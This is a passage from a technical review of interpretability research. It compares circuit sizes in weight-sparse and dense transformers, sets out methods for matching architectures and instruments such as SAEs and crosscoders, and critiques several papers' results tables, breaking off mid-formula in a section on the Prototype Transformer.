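At a comparable pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in the dense one. The ratio was roughly the same at every target loss tested. The circuits also passed the reverse test, since removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

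The factor of 16 depends partly on what counts as an edge. Gao and colleagues pruned nodes, so in a dense model every weight between two surviving nodes stays in the circuit. If ten neurons read from ten channels, a dense matrix contributes 100 edges, many of which may hardly matter. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that pruning edges directly would be better. Doing so might shrink the dense circuits more than the sparse ones.

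### How a sparse model closes a quotation

The quotation-mark circuit, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges, is small enough to describe in full. Two neurons in the first feedforward layer respond to the token that opens the string. One, the quote detector, is positive for either kind of quotation mark. The other, the quote-type classifier, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

The quote detector determines which token a later attention head attends to, and the classifier determines what the head copies. For each earlier token, the head multiplies a number from the current position (the query) by a number from that token (the key), and softmax converts the products into attention weights. The query is nearly constant and the key is the quote detector's output, so the opening mark gets most of the attention.

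Suppose the product is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens. The mark's attention weight is then

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 9} = \frac{148.4}{157.4} = 0.94$$

If the classifier's value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other tokens contribute nothing, the head outputs 0.94 or −0.94. A positive output makes the model close the string with a double mark, and a negative one with a single mark. (These numbers are invented, but the steps are the ones Gao and colleagues found.)

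The four central components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task uses 9 of them. Some of the nodes have a single meaning across all the training text, but others also respond to unrelated things.

A second circuit counts how deeply lists are nested. One attention head averages an open-bracket signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head thresholds that average to detect nested lists. If this explanation is right, the model should mistake long nested lists for flat ones. Two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but among 100 tokens they average 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 produced by one bracket among 10. The full model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did similarly capable dense models. Such a successful prediction is much better evidence of understanding than a low edge count.

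These examples are favourable cases. Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits because they looked simple, and studied each by hand for about a day. Their simplified account of the nesting circuit covers six channels with 283 edges to the rest of the network, and leaves out components with another 1,217 edges.

### How the frontier moves

Making the weights sparser at a fixed total size gave smaller circuits but a higher loss. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed reduced both circuit size and loss. The wider model has more positions for the same number of nonzero weights, and fewer of them per neuron. Extra width improved the trade-off as it had in Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks, here in transformers trained on code.

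More training, by contrast, lowered the loss but generally made the pruned circuits larger. A comparison at equal loss could therefore favour the model that reached that loss with fewer training tokens, so the results also need to include token counts.

Some activation sparsity also helped, but too much made the frontier worse, which agrees with the chess results. Gao and colleagues could not yet scale the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of equal capability. The forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls this a "terrible cost" but argues that weight sparsity is a very straightforward way to guarantee sparse interactions between parts.

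Gao and colleagues say that circuit size is "only a proxy for interpretability", and one of their experiments illustrates why. They replaced each node in a circuit with a switch with only two values, because a feature that is simply on or off is easier to explain than one whose strength also matters. The results were noisy, but circuits from models with more nonzero weights generally tolerated the replacement better. So as the weights became sparser, the circuits got smaller, but their nodes became harder to describe as on or off.

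### What a circuit's size depends on

No practical search is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit, so every published size is an upper limit. Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits with learned pruning than with a simpler method that ranked nodes by gradients. They retuned the pruning settings for every combination of model and task, with 256 trials each. A comparison that tuned the pruning for one architecture and reused the settings for another would favour the first.

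The ablation method can also affect these scores. In *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller and colleagues examined how much such scores depend on how researchers test a circuit. Yan, Huang and colleagues cite that paper in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) when they say that even the value given to an ablated activation can affect the result.

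In early experiments, Gao and colleagues tried activation patching, which replaces activations with those from a paired prompt rather than with averages. It gave good scores more easily but missed parts of the computation. In the set-or-string task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching leaves the name's representation unchanged, and the part of the model that copies the name appears unnecessary.

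Mean ablation is stricter, but holding a node at its mean activation might hide the variation that makes the node matter. Gao and colleagues would prefer causal scrubbing, which replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from random training text, and they admit that their circuits do not fully pass it. Drori (2026) replicated their main results in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* but presented evidence that the circuits do not reflect what the model computes. If so, the circuits could be misleading explanations of the full model even though they are small and readable.

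Yan and colleagues found a related problem when they compared two sparse versions of GPT-2 Small. They trained one with sparse weights, and made the other by rewriting each weight matrix of the ordinary GPT-2 as a product of two sparse matrices and then fine-tuning the result. Both had 26.77 million nonzero weights in their transformer blocks, and their losses were almost equal, at 3.45 and 3.44 nats. The two models' circuits were broadly comparable on two of the four tasks. On the other two, ablating the circuits in the model trained with sparse weights hardly hurt performance and sometimes improved it, so those circuits are a poor explanation of how the model performs the tasks.

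This result shows that two models with nearly the same loss and the same number of weights can differ in whether their circuits are necessary. Counting edges alone would not reveal this difference. The experiment did not replicate Gao and colleagues' models, because only about 68% of the weights were zero and Yan and colleagues had turned off the limit on activations.

They also showed that a circuit's size depends on how the model is written down. They rewrote one matrix of GPT-2 exactly as a product of two dense matrices, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Circuits through these dense factors needed more edges than circuits through the sparse factors, which closely approximate the same matrix. Whether a dense model's circuits count as large therefore depends partly on the units used to measure them.

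### Explaining single weights

All 20 of Gao and colleagues' tasks are narrow, and a weight with one role in a task may have others elsewhere. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore tested weights one at a time on general text. They set a weight to zero, recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most, and gave them to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions. Each function was a guess about when the weight matters, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

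To test a guess, they removed the weight everywhere except where the function returned true. If $L_0$ is the original loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight restored only at those places, then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

The inverse score uses the same formula as recovery, but with the weight restored only where the function is false. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss from 3.000 to 3.010. Restoring it where the function is true gives a loss of 3.001, and restoring it where the function is false gives 3.008. Recovery is then 0.9 and the inverse is 0.2. The final score is the smaller of recovery and one minus the inverse, which is 0.8 here, and a weight needs at least 0.75 to pass. The function must also be true for no more than half of all tokens, because a function that was always true would have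 perfect recovery.

They tested Gao and colleagues' code model, a sparse and a dense model that Drori had trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70M. The percentages of nonzero weights that passed were:

| Model | Text used to write the function | New text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code model, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Stories model, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Stories model, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
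| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The abstract's range of 12 to 31% for sparse models matches none of these columns. The two stories models make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and a training corpus. Their strictest rates differ by 8.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.3, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Judged by the first column alone, dense models would have seemed far more interpretable than they were on new text.

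Interpretable weights were most common among those with large effects, and dense models have few of these because they spread their computation over many more weights. At 98% sparsity, 10,000 positions in a matrix hold 200 nonzero weights, of which about 19 (9.6%) are interpretable. In the dense model, all 10,000 are nonzero, and 150 (1.5%) are interpretable. The dense model therefore has more interpretable weights, but they are a much smaller share of the weights someone would have to explain.

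Changing the language model that wrote the functions moved the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the ranking of the four models. The functions describe when a weight matters, mostly in terms of one or two nearby tokens, but not what it contributes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest using the rate to compare architectures, much as perplexity is used to compare capability. That would require everyone to write the functions with the same language model and the same number of guesses.

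### Small circuits in ordinary neurons

The results so far suggest that dense models are hard to interpret unless someone retrains them or fits a dictionary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) challenges this with Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary dense model over 100 times the size of Pythia-70M. It uses the subject–verb agreement tasks from Marks and colleagues, in which a model must continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has".

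They scored each circuit by the difference between the model's logits (its scores before softmax) for the right and wrong verbs. If m is that difference, M the whole model, C the circuit alone and ∅ the model with every node ablated, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

If m is 4 for the whole model, 0 with everything ablated and 3.6 for the circuit alone, faithfulness is 0.9. Completeness uses the same formula with only the circuit ablated, and should be close to 0.

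About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both, and SAE features did no better for a given circuit size. Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons for two reasons. Researchers had often used the outputs of the feedforward layer, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Using the hidden activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The rest of the gap disappeared when Arora and colleagues ranked neurons with RelP instead of the usual method, integrated gradients. Integrated gradients averages gradients over several steps between two inputs, while RelP uses a single gradient pass in which it treats the nonlinear parts of the network as linear.

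Neither change altered Llama's weights, so its perplexity stayed the same while its measured circuits shrank by far more than the 16-fold difference in circuit size between Gao and colleagues' sparse and dense models. The two factors come from different models and tasks and count different things (nodes for Llama, edges for the code models), so one doesn't offset the other. But they make it risky to credit an architecture with smaller circuits unless the dense baseline has been measured with the best available units and ranking method.

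Some of these neurons also have roles that people can name. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons that were important when the model answered a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital in most of 50 similar questions.

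The dense model is still harder to read than a weight-sparse one. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and the connections are a bigger obstacle. For subject–verb agreement, they needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness, whereas the quotation-mark circuit has nine edges. The tasks differ, but a gap this large suggests that a dense model can use few neurons for a task and still connect them in a way nobody can follow by hand.

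## Setting up a comparison and reading its results table

The circuits in Llama are hard to compare with those in the weight-sparse code models because the models differ in size, training text and what counts as a part. Anyone who compares two architectures has to hold some of these equal, and that choice can determine which architecture looks more interpretable.

### What to hold equal

Suppose researchers train architectures A and B on the same text, save each model at three points, and measure its loss and the average size of its circuits. The numbers are invented:

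| Training tokens | A: loss | A: edges | B: loss | B: edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 3.20 | 100 | 3.30 | 80 |
| 10 billion | 3.10 | 125 | 3.20 | 110 |
| 20 billion | 3.00 | 160 | 3.10 | 150 |

In every row, where both models have seen the same data, B has the smaller circuits. But at the same loss of 3.10, A's circuits have 125 edges and B's have 150. B's circuits were smaller at equal data only because B had learned less. If B also needs twice as much computation per token, comparing the models at equal compute means comparing A's last row with B's middle row. A then has the lower loss and B has the smaller circuits, so neither is better on both measures. The example assumes that circuits grow with training, as Gao and colleagues generally found in their own models.

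Comparing models at equal loss is the best way to test whether a design makes a model easier to understand, because it rules out the explanation that one model learned less. Comparing them at equal compute is more useful to someone with a fixed budget. The 16-fold difference in circuit size between sparse and dense code models holds at equal loss, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to reach that loss. A dense model trained with that much compute would reach a far lower loss, and the experiment doesn't show how large its circuits would be.

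Measuring several saved versions of each model lets readers apply either rule without extra training. A version saved partway through a run is an imperfect substitute for a model that finished training at that point, because the learning rate usually falls towards the end of a run and the loss drops with it.

Two models can also reach the same average loss by being good at different things. Gao and colleagues checked for this by comparing losses token by token. The losses of their sparse and dense models were about as strongly correlated as those of two dense models trained from different random seeds. This makes it more plausible that the sparse models had learned roughly the same things as the dense ones.

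Matching parameter counts requires deciding which parameters to count. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared the transformer Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, which has no attention. Going by their names, Pythia is 23% larger. But it stores separate matrices for reading tokens in and for predicting them, while Mamba uses one matrix for both, and this difference alone accounts for about 30 million parameters. A mixture-of-experts model stores more weights than a dense model with the same number of active parameters, and does less computation per token than a dense model with the same total.

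The number of nonzero weights is a poor guide to training compute, because Gao and colleagues' training method still computes a gradient for every position in each matrix, including the zeros. It is also a poor guide to running time, because an H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion outside the circuits built for dense blocks.

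Training every architecture with the same settings can also be unfair. Gao and colleagues found that sparser models need higher learning rates, so they searched for a good rate in every experiment. A single shared rate would probably have given the sparser models a worse loss for a reason unrelated to their design. It is fairer to give each architecture the same number of tuning runs.

### Converting a loss gap into a model size

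A gap of 0.01 nats is hard to interpret when deciding whether to adopt a design. Elhage and colleagues made such gaps easier to judge by converting them into model sizes. They trained the baseline design at several sizes to get a scaling curve of loss against size, then found the size at which the baseline would reach the new model's loss. In their example, a baseline with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 2.3 and one with 2 billion has a loss of 2.1. If a SoLU model with 1 billion parameters also reaches 2.1, it performs like a baseline twice its size.

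Scaling curves often come close to a power law, $L = aN^{-\alpha}$, where N is the number of parameters. The equivalent size, as a multiple of the real one, is then

$$m = \left(\frac{L_{\text{baseline}}}{L_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Elhage and colleagues' models had between 10 million and 50 billion parameters, a 5,000-fold range, and losses between 1.6 and 3 nats. If the smallest model had a loss of 3 and the largest a loss of 1.6, the scaling exponent α is ln(3/1.6)/ln 5,000, or 0.074. Lowering the loss by 0.01 nats is then equivalent to adding 4.6% more parameters where the baseline loss is 3, and 8.9% more where it is 1.6. The perplexity gap is 1% in both cases, but closing it takes a larger percentage increase in parameters for a large model because the loss curve flattens.

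By this conversion, the largest SoLU model with the extra LayerNorm performed like a baseline 1.01 times its size. Elhage and colleagues think differences this small are more likely than not to be noise. The same curve also converts equivalent size to loss. At a baseline loss of 2 nats, the 30% to 50% drop in equivalent size for SoLU without the LayerNorm corresponds to a loss increase of about 0.05 to 0.10 nats, or a 5% to 11% increase in perplexity.

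The baseline curve has to come from the same text and tokenizer as the new model, and extending it beyond the sizes researchers trained is risky. For a mixture-of-experts model, plotting loss against training compute avoids the choice between active and total parameters.

### One instrument for two architectures

Two well-matched models may still have different kinds of parts. An expert is a whole group of neurons, while a prototype is a stored vector that a model compares with its input. Suppose people can name the roles of 6 of the 8 experts (75%) in one model and 40% of the neurons in another. These percentages are not directly comparable, because an expert that handles punctuation could still contain 2,048 neurons that nobody understands.

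SAEs offer a common unit because they can describe any vector. But a researcher has to train one for each model, and one SAE may fit its model better than the other does. Wang and colleagues' study helps show how much this matters. Mamba is a state space model. It carries forward a fixed-size summary, called the state, and updates it at every token, whereas a transformer looks back over all the earlier tokens. Mamba has no close counterpart to a transformer's feedforward neurons.

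The two models shared a tokenizer, a training corpus and a residual stream of 768 numbers. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features after every block, 12 for Pythia and 24 for Mamba. They recorded all the features' activations on a million tokens and looked for each Pythia feature's closest match:

$$\rho_i = \max_j \operatorname{corr}\left(v_i^{\text{Pythia}},\, v_j^{\text{other}}\right)$$

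Here $v_i$ is the list of feature i's activations on those tokens. To find out what a good match would look like, they also compared Pythia with itself:

| Pythia's features compared with | Mean of the best correlations |
|---|---|
| new SAEs trained on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| SAEs trained on a Pythia model with another random seed | 0.76 |
| SAEs trained on Mamba | 0.74 |

Retraining only the SAEs lowered the score from a perfect 1 to 0.81. Using a different training run of the language model lowered it by another 0.05, and using a different architecture by another 0.02. Retraining the SAEs therefore accounted for far more of the mismatch than the change in architecture did. Someone who saw only the final score of 0.74 could easily have blamed the mismatch on Mamba. Single neurons showed almost no similarity between the two models.

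The last step may be an underestimate. Mamba has twice as many layers, so each Pythia feature had about 590,000 candidates in Mamba and 295,000 in the second Pythia model. A maximum over more candidates tends to be higher.

How well features match is also different from how interpretable they are. Wang and colleagues found that pairs with correlations near 1 mostly responded to single tokens, while more complex features usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Features below 0.2 mostly had no pattern the researchers could recognise. An architecture with many single-token features would therefore match well, even though researchers have also found such features in untrained networks.

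When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with RWKV, another architecture without attention, its scores were slightly lower than Mamba's. They suspected that the SAE training or some unknown factor caused the gap, and rightly declined to conclude that RWKV is less like a transformer. They also note that SAEs capture only some of a model's features, and that the missing features could be the ones that differ between models.

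A later study, *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026), was less careful about matching its SAEs. The researchers used a ready-made SAE with 32,768 features for Pythia-70M but trained their own, with 12,288 features, for Mamba-130M. One Mamba feature responded to table timestamps, slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters in foreign words. Its closest match in Pythia responded only to the line break after a timestamp. The researchers suggest that Mamba's limited state forces it to combine unrelated things.

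The smaller dictionary could also explain this observation, because it has fewer features to divide the patterns among. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge the difference in dictionary size, but argue that the pattern in Mamba is too structured and specific to come from it. Training an SAE with 12,288 features on Pythia would test this directly, by showing whether its features also combine patterns this way. The researchers call the observation hypothesis-generating, which is fair for a single pair of features.

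Nagaraj and colleagues' headline result, that 99.98% of Mamba's features have a strong counterpart in Pythia, needs a chance baseline. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of tokens that activate both features divided by the number that activate at least one. The best match in the study scored only 0.41. At that score, two equally common features share 58% of their tokens. They counted any score above 0.35 as aligned, a threshold they chose after seeing the scores. Two unrelated features that are each active on half of all tokens would score 0.33 by chance, because a quarter of the tokens would activate both and three quarters would activate at least one. Comparing random pairs of features, which they recommend for future work, would show whether 0.35 is above chance.

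Training one dictionary on both models at once avoids some of these problems. *Crosscoders*, as such dictionaries are called, have one coefficient for each feature and a separate direction for it in each model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) divides the features into a shared set S and two sets, A and B, that each belong to one model:

$$x^A \approx \sum_{i \in A \cup S} c_i\, d_i^A, \qquad x^B \approx \sum_{i \in B \cup S} c_i\, d_i^B$$

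Ordinary crosscoders almost never produce features exclusive to one model, because training rewards features that help reconstruct both. The new version reserves space for such features, but the researcher chooses how many there will be before training, so their number doesn't measure how much the models differ.

Testing an instrument on a model with known features also helps. In *Sparse Transformer*, the output of each feedforward layer is a sum of a few value vectors, one for each active neuron, so the vectors the instrument should recover are known. The paper compares an SAE, which reconstructs the layer's output, with a transcoder, which learns to predict the output from the layer's input. On the same model, the transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower, and its directions had a cosine similarity to the true vectors that was 52.6% higher on average. If one study measured a transformer with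 an SAE and another measured Mamba with a transcoder, a gap of this size in the quality of the features could be due entirely to the choice of instrument.

Methods for finding circuits can also favour one architecture. Wang and colleagues studied induction, in which a model that has seen "Mary Smith" continues a later "Mary" with "Smith". In transformers, the later "Mary" retrieves the surname from the position of "Smith". In Mamba, the information mostly enters the state of layer 17 one token after "Smith". Replacing that layer's input at the token after "Smith" lowered the score for the right answer by 9 to 17 logits, while replacing it at "Smith" itself changed the score by at most 0.01. A researcher who tested the position of "Smith" because it matters in transformers would have missed this part of Mamba's circuit.

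### Self-ablation and its results table

*Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues, 2025) is a small study that reports several metrics alongside perplexity, so it is good practice for reading such tables. It trains transformers to rely on a few neurons and attention units at a time, using extra weights that give each one a relevance score. During training, the model computes its output twice, once normally and once with only the k highest-scoring units switched on, and training minimises the sum of the two losses. Removing the extra weights after training leaves an ordinary transformer.

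Choosing the top k is an abrupt operation with no useful gradient, so the training step uses smooth weights instead:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{(x_i-\gamma)/T}}{\sum_j e^{(x_j-\gamma)/T}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{x_k+x_{k+1}}{2}, \qquad T = x_k - x_{k+1}$$

Here $x_k$ is the k-th highest score. For scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 with k = 2, the model switches on the first two units, while the gradient uses the weights 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The value of γ does not affect these weights, because the factor $e^{-\gamma/T}$ appears in every term and cancels, although Ferrao and colleagues describe γ as a threshold between relevant and irrelevant units.

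In the local version, each block scores its own units. The global version runs the whole network once, scores every unit, and then runs it again with the chosen ones. The models have about 3 million parameters and eight blocks, and they learned from TinyStories, a set of 2 million simple synthetic stories. The main results are:

| Model | Perplexity | Increase | Circuit edges | SAE L0 | CE score | L1 |
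|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.73 | – | 79 | 7.22 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Global, k = 8 | 6.97 | 21.6% | 70 | 5.22 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Local, k = 8 | 6.47 | 12.9% | 36 | 5.00 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Global, k = 4 | 6.73 | 17.5% | 41 | 4.90 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Local, k = 4 | 6.58 | 14.8% | 30 | 4.01 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Global, k = 2 | 6.66 | 16.2% | 30 | 4.57 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Local, k = 2 | 6.55 | 14.3% | 54 | 4.90 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
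| Global, k = 1 | 6.49 | 13.3% | 38 | 5.48 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Local, k = 1 | 6.58 | 14.8% | 36 | 5.33 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The percentage increases in perplexity are not in the original table. Ferrao and colleagues put the increase at "no more than 20%", but it is 21.6% for the global model with k = 8. They also write in their abstract that the gains come "without compromising language modelling performance", which is hard to reconcile with an increase of at least 12.9% in every row. The gaps in loss are 0.12 to 0.20 nats, which is 12 to 20 times the 0.01 nats that separated most SoLU models from their baselines. Converting these gaps into a model size would require baselines of other sizes trained on TinyStories.

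**Circuit edges.** The task is to complete sentences such as "Then, Mark and Anna went to the park. Mark gave a ball to" with the right name. Automatic Circuit Discovery keeps a connection, or edge, if replacing its activity with that from an altered prompt changes the output by more than a threshold of 0.03. A higher threshold leaves fewer edges. The paper's appendix describes this correctly, but its main text reverses the relationship. The edges connect large components such as whole attention heads, so the counts are not comparable with Gao and colleagues' counts of individual weights.

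A fixed threshold doesn't guarantee that the circuits perform equally well. A model that is bad at the task could have a small circuit, since its output might hardly depend on the names. The table doesn't include task accuracy, so poor performance could explain some of the fall from 79 edges to 30. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by pruning every model to the same task loss.

**SAE L0 and CE score.** The SAEs reconstruct the output of the feedforward layer in the second-to-last block. The CE score is similar to the fraction of loss recovered, and higher is better. All eight ablated models have a lower L0 and a higher CE score than the baseline, so the lower L0 did not come from a worse reconstruction. The CE scores are still fairly low, from 0.63 to 0.72, and the SAEs cover only one layer.

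The introduction describes the L1 column as a measure of activations, while the methods section calls it a normalised sum of the model's weights. The difference matters because the paper's subtitle, *More Interpretability, Less Sparsity*, depends on this column. Under either definition, L1 depends on scale, and the models were trained without weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, so the ablated models could simply have larger weights. The Gini index or the share of values near zero would be better evidence about sparsity.

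Ferrao and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o mini could explain the neurons and predict their activations, but only for the baseline and the global model with k = 2. The mean explanation score was 0.41 for the baseline and 0.46 for the global model. Sampling error is probably tiny because they scored every neuron. But the scores come from one training run of each design, and another run could produce a different mean.

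A separate analysis used entropy to measure how varied each neuron's activating tokens were. Entropy was lower in the ablated model in five of the eight layers, which suggests more specialised neurons, but higher in the other three.

### How firm the differences are

The table has no error bars, and the only random seed in the listed settings is the one for the SAEs. The edge counts suggest a good deal of noise. As k falls from 8 to 1, the counts for the local models go from 36 to 30, 54 and 36, with no clear trend.

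The spread of the eight ablated models gives a rough yardstick. It probably overstates the effect of chance on those models, because their settings differ as well:

| Measure | Baseline | Mean of the eight | Standard deviation | Gap ÷ deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 5.73 | 6.63 | 0.16 | 5.6 |
| Circuit edges | 79 | 41.9 | 13.7 | 2.7 |
| SAE L0 | 7.22 | 4.93 | 0.47 | 4.9 |
| CE score | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 1.9 |
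| L1 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 6.0 |

By this standard, the increase in perplexity is better supported than the reduction in circuit size. There is also only one baseline run, which could be unusual. If self-ablation had no effect on circuits, the baseline would still have the most edges of the nine models one time in nine. With three runs of each design, the chance that all three ablated runs would have fewer edges than all three baselines falls to 1 in 20, and with four runs of each it is 1 in 70. Models this small take little compute to train, so repeated runs would have been a better use of compute than more values of k.

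The comparison also lacks a baseline with the same loss as the ablated models. Extra training enlarged the circuits in Gao and colleagues' models, so a baseline stopped at a perplexity of 6.58 might have fewer than 79 edges. A smaller baseline that finished training at that perplexity would also be a useful control and would add a point to the scaling curve. Without either control, part of the gain in the edges column could be there because the ablated models learned less.

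### Working out the frontier

Sorting the models from lowest to highest perplexity, with the fewest edges first when perplexities tie, shows which models are on the frontier for perplexity and edges. A model is on the frontier only if it has fewer edges than every model above it.

| Model | Perplexity | Edges | Fewest edges above it | On the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5.73 | 79 | – | yes |
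| Local, k = 8 | 6.47 | 36 | 79 | yes |
| Global, k = 1 | 6.49 | 38 | 36 | no |
| Local, k = 2 | 6.55 | 54 | 36 | no |
| Local, k = 4 | 6.58 | 30 | 36 | yes |
| Local, k = 1 | 6.58 | 36 | 30 | no |
| Global, k = 2 | 6.66 | 30 | 30 | no |
| Global, k = 4 | 6.73 | 41 | 30 | no |
| Global, k = 8 | 6.97 | 70 | 30 | no |

The global model with k = 2 has as few edges as the local model with k = 4 but a higher perplexity, so it can be excluded, which leaves three models. Ferrao and colleagues emphasise the local model with k = 4, which has 49 fewer edges than the baseline. The local model with k = 8 has 43 fewer edges than the baseline, and its perplexity is 1.7% lower than that of the k = 4 model. The edge counts vary too much for one run of each to show which of these two local models has the smaller circuits.

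The baseline has the lowest perplexity and the lowest L1. If a lower L1 counts as more interpretable, the baseline is the only model on the Pareto frontier for these two measures, and self-ablation made the models worse on both. The original table has an arrow showing which direction is better for every measure except L1.

The best model depends on the column. The baseline is best on perplexity and L1, two models tie on edges, the local model with k = 4 has the lowest SAE L0, and the local model with k = 8 has the highest CE score. Averaging the columns into one score would hide these differences, and the ranking would depend on the weights chosen. It is better to choose the main interpretability metric before training and report the others beside it.

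### A checklist for results

The following checklist is an original proposal based on the cases above, not an established standard.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | Test text, tokenizer and context length; loss in nats; percentage gap; equivalent model size if a scaling curve is available |
| Matching | Loss, training tokens, compute, total and active parameters for every model, and which of them are equal; number of tuning runs per design |
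| Human ratings | The question, the pass mark, the time per unit and the range of activations on display |
| Coherence | The judge's task, the accuracy of guessing and the method of choosing intruders |
| Explanation scores | Explainer and judge models, type of test, share of active examples and number of live features |
| SAE L0 | Dictionary size, reconstruction error and loss after substitution, at several values of L0 and for at least two SAE seeds |
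| Sparsity of activations or weights | Which numbers the formula uses, and whether the result depends on their scale |
| Known labels | The full list of labels and the number of candidate units in each model |
| Circuit size | Definition of nodes and edges, ablation method, and the accuracy of both the full model and the circuit |
| Sampling | Number of units, layers, selection rule and standard error of the difference |
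| Judges | Who or what they are, whether they know which model a unit comes from, and how well they agree |
| Controls | An untrained version of each architecture, and a baseline with the same loss as the new design |
| Seeds | Number of training runs per design, with the result of each run |

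## What interpretable architectures cost in perplexity

Designers usually make a network easier to interpret by forbidding some of its connections or activations. With perfect training, such a restriction could never lower the loss on the training text, because an unrestricted model of the same size can do anything the restricted one does. A restricted model could still do better in practice, because training is imperfect and the restriction can save computation that the designer then uses to add neurons, making the model larger. Tests of five recent designs gave conflicting results on whether interpretability worsens perplexity.

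### Designs that raise the loss

In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) split the residual stream in two. Attention writes only to a token stream and the feedforward layers write only to a context stream, so a reader can tell which kind of layer produced which information. They also restrict how attention heads exchange information. Dense mixing, used in ordinary transformers, multiplies the outputs of all heads by one full matrix. Independent mixing gives each head its own small matrix, so nothing passes between heads. Kronecker mixing, which they recommend, only lets heads add scaled copies of one another's outputs. If head 1 holds (1, 2), head 2 holds (4, 6) and the weights are 1 and 0.5, the new head 1 holds (3, 5). With six heads and a stream of 516 numbers, a dense matrix has 266,256 entries and a Kronecker one has 36, few enough to read as a table.

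They trained models of about 29 million parameters on school materials. The perplexities below follow from their rounded losses:

| Mixing in attention / feedforward | Loss | Reported rise in loss | Perplexity | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense / dense | 2.42 | – | 11.2 | – |
| Kronecker / dense | 2.48 | 2.5% | 11.9 | 6% |
| Independent / dense | 2.50 | 3.3% | 12.2 | 8% |
| Independent / independent | 2.62 | 7.9% | 13.7 | 22% |

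The rise in perplexity depends on the increase in loss measured in nats. Kronecker mixing raises loss by 2.5% from a baseline of 2.42 nats, an increase of 0.06 nats, which raises perplexity by about 6%. With a baseline of 3.5 nats, the same 2.5% would raise perplexity by 9%. Percentage increases in loss therefore can't be compared between papers without the baseline losses.

The baseline here already has the split stream, so it also differs from an ordinary transformer. In a separate experiment with Kronecker mixing, splitting the stream raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67, which adds another 9% to perplexity. Together, the two gaps come to 0.15 nats, or about 16% in perplexity, for the recommended design. That sum is rough because the experiments used different vocabularies and lengths of training. The paper's losses also vary a good deal between tables. The six-head Kronecker model has a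 loss of 2.48 in one table and 2.84 in another with nearly the same setup, a difference six times as large as the increase in loss from Kronecker mixing. That increase looks steadier, at 0.04 nats in a third table.

The evidence for interpretability is thinner than the evidence on loss. With independent attention, one head attended most strongly to the right antecedent of a pronoun or description in 48.3% of test cases, while the heads of the dense model managed 25% to 30% each. This suggests more specialised heads, but it is one task, and the comparison doesn't include the recommended Kronecker design. Kerce and Fox also sharpened the attention weights until each position attended almost entirely to one token, and they take the models' survival as a sign of discrete, readable algorithms. The dense model survived too. Its loss rose by 20%, compared with 16% for Kronecker mixing and 27% for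 independent attention, so the test gives little reason to credit the restrictions. (Even the 16% is a 35% rise in perplexity.)

Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Transformer*, replaced attention altogether. Each layer has 32 prototypes, which are learned vectors, and each prototype controls a channel that carries information forward through the text. A token writes to the channels whose prototypes it resembles, and later tokens read from them in a similar way. Channel k holds a weighted average of what earlier tokens wrote:

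$$m_{k,i} = \frac{\sum_{j<i} \beta_k^{\,i-j}\, w_{k,j}\, V x_j}{\sum_{j<i} \beta_k^{\,i-j}\, w_{k,j}}$$

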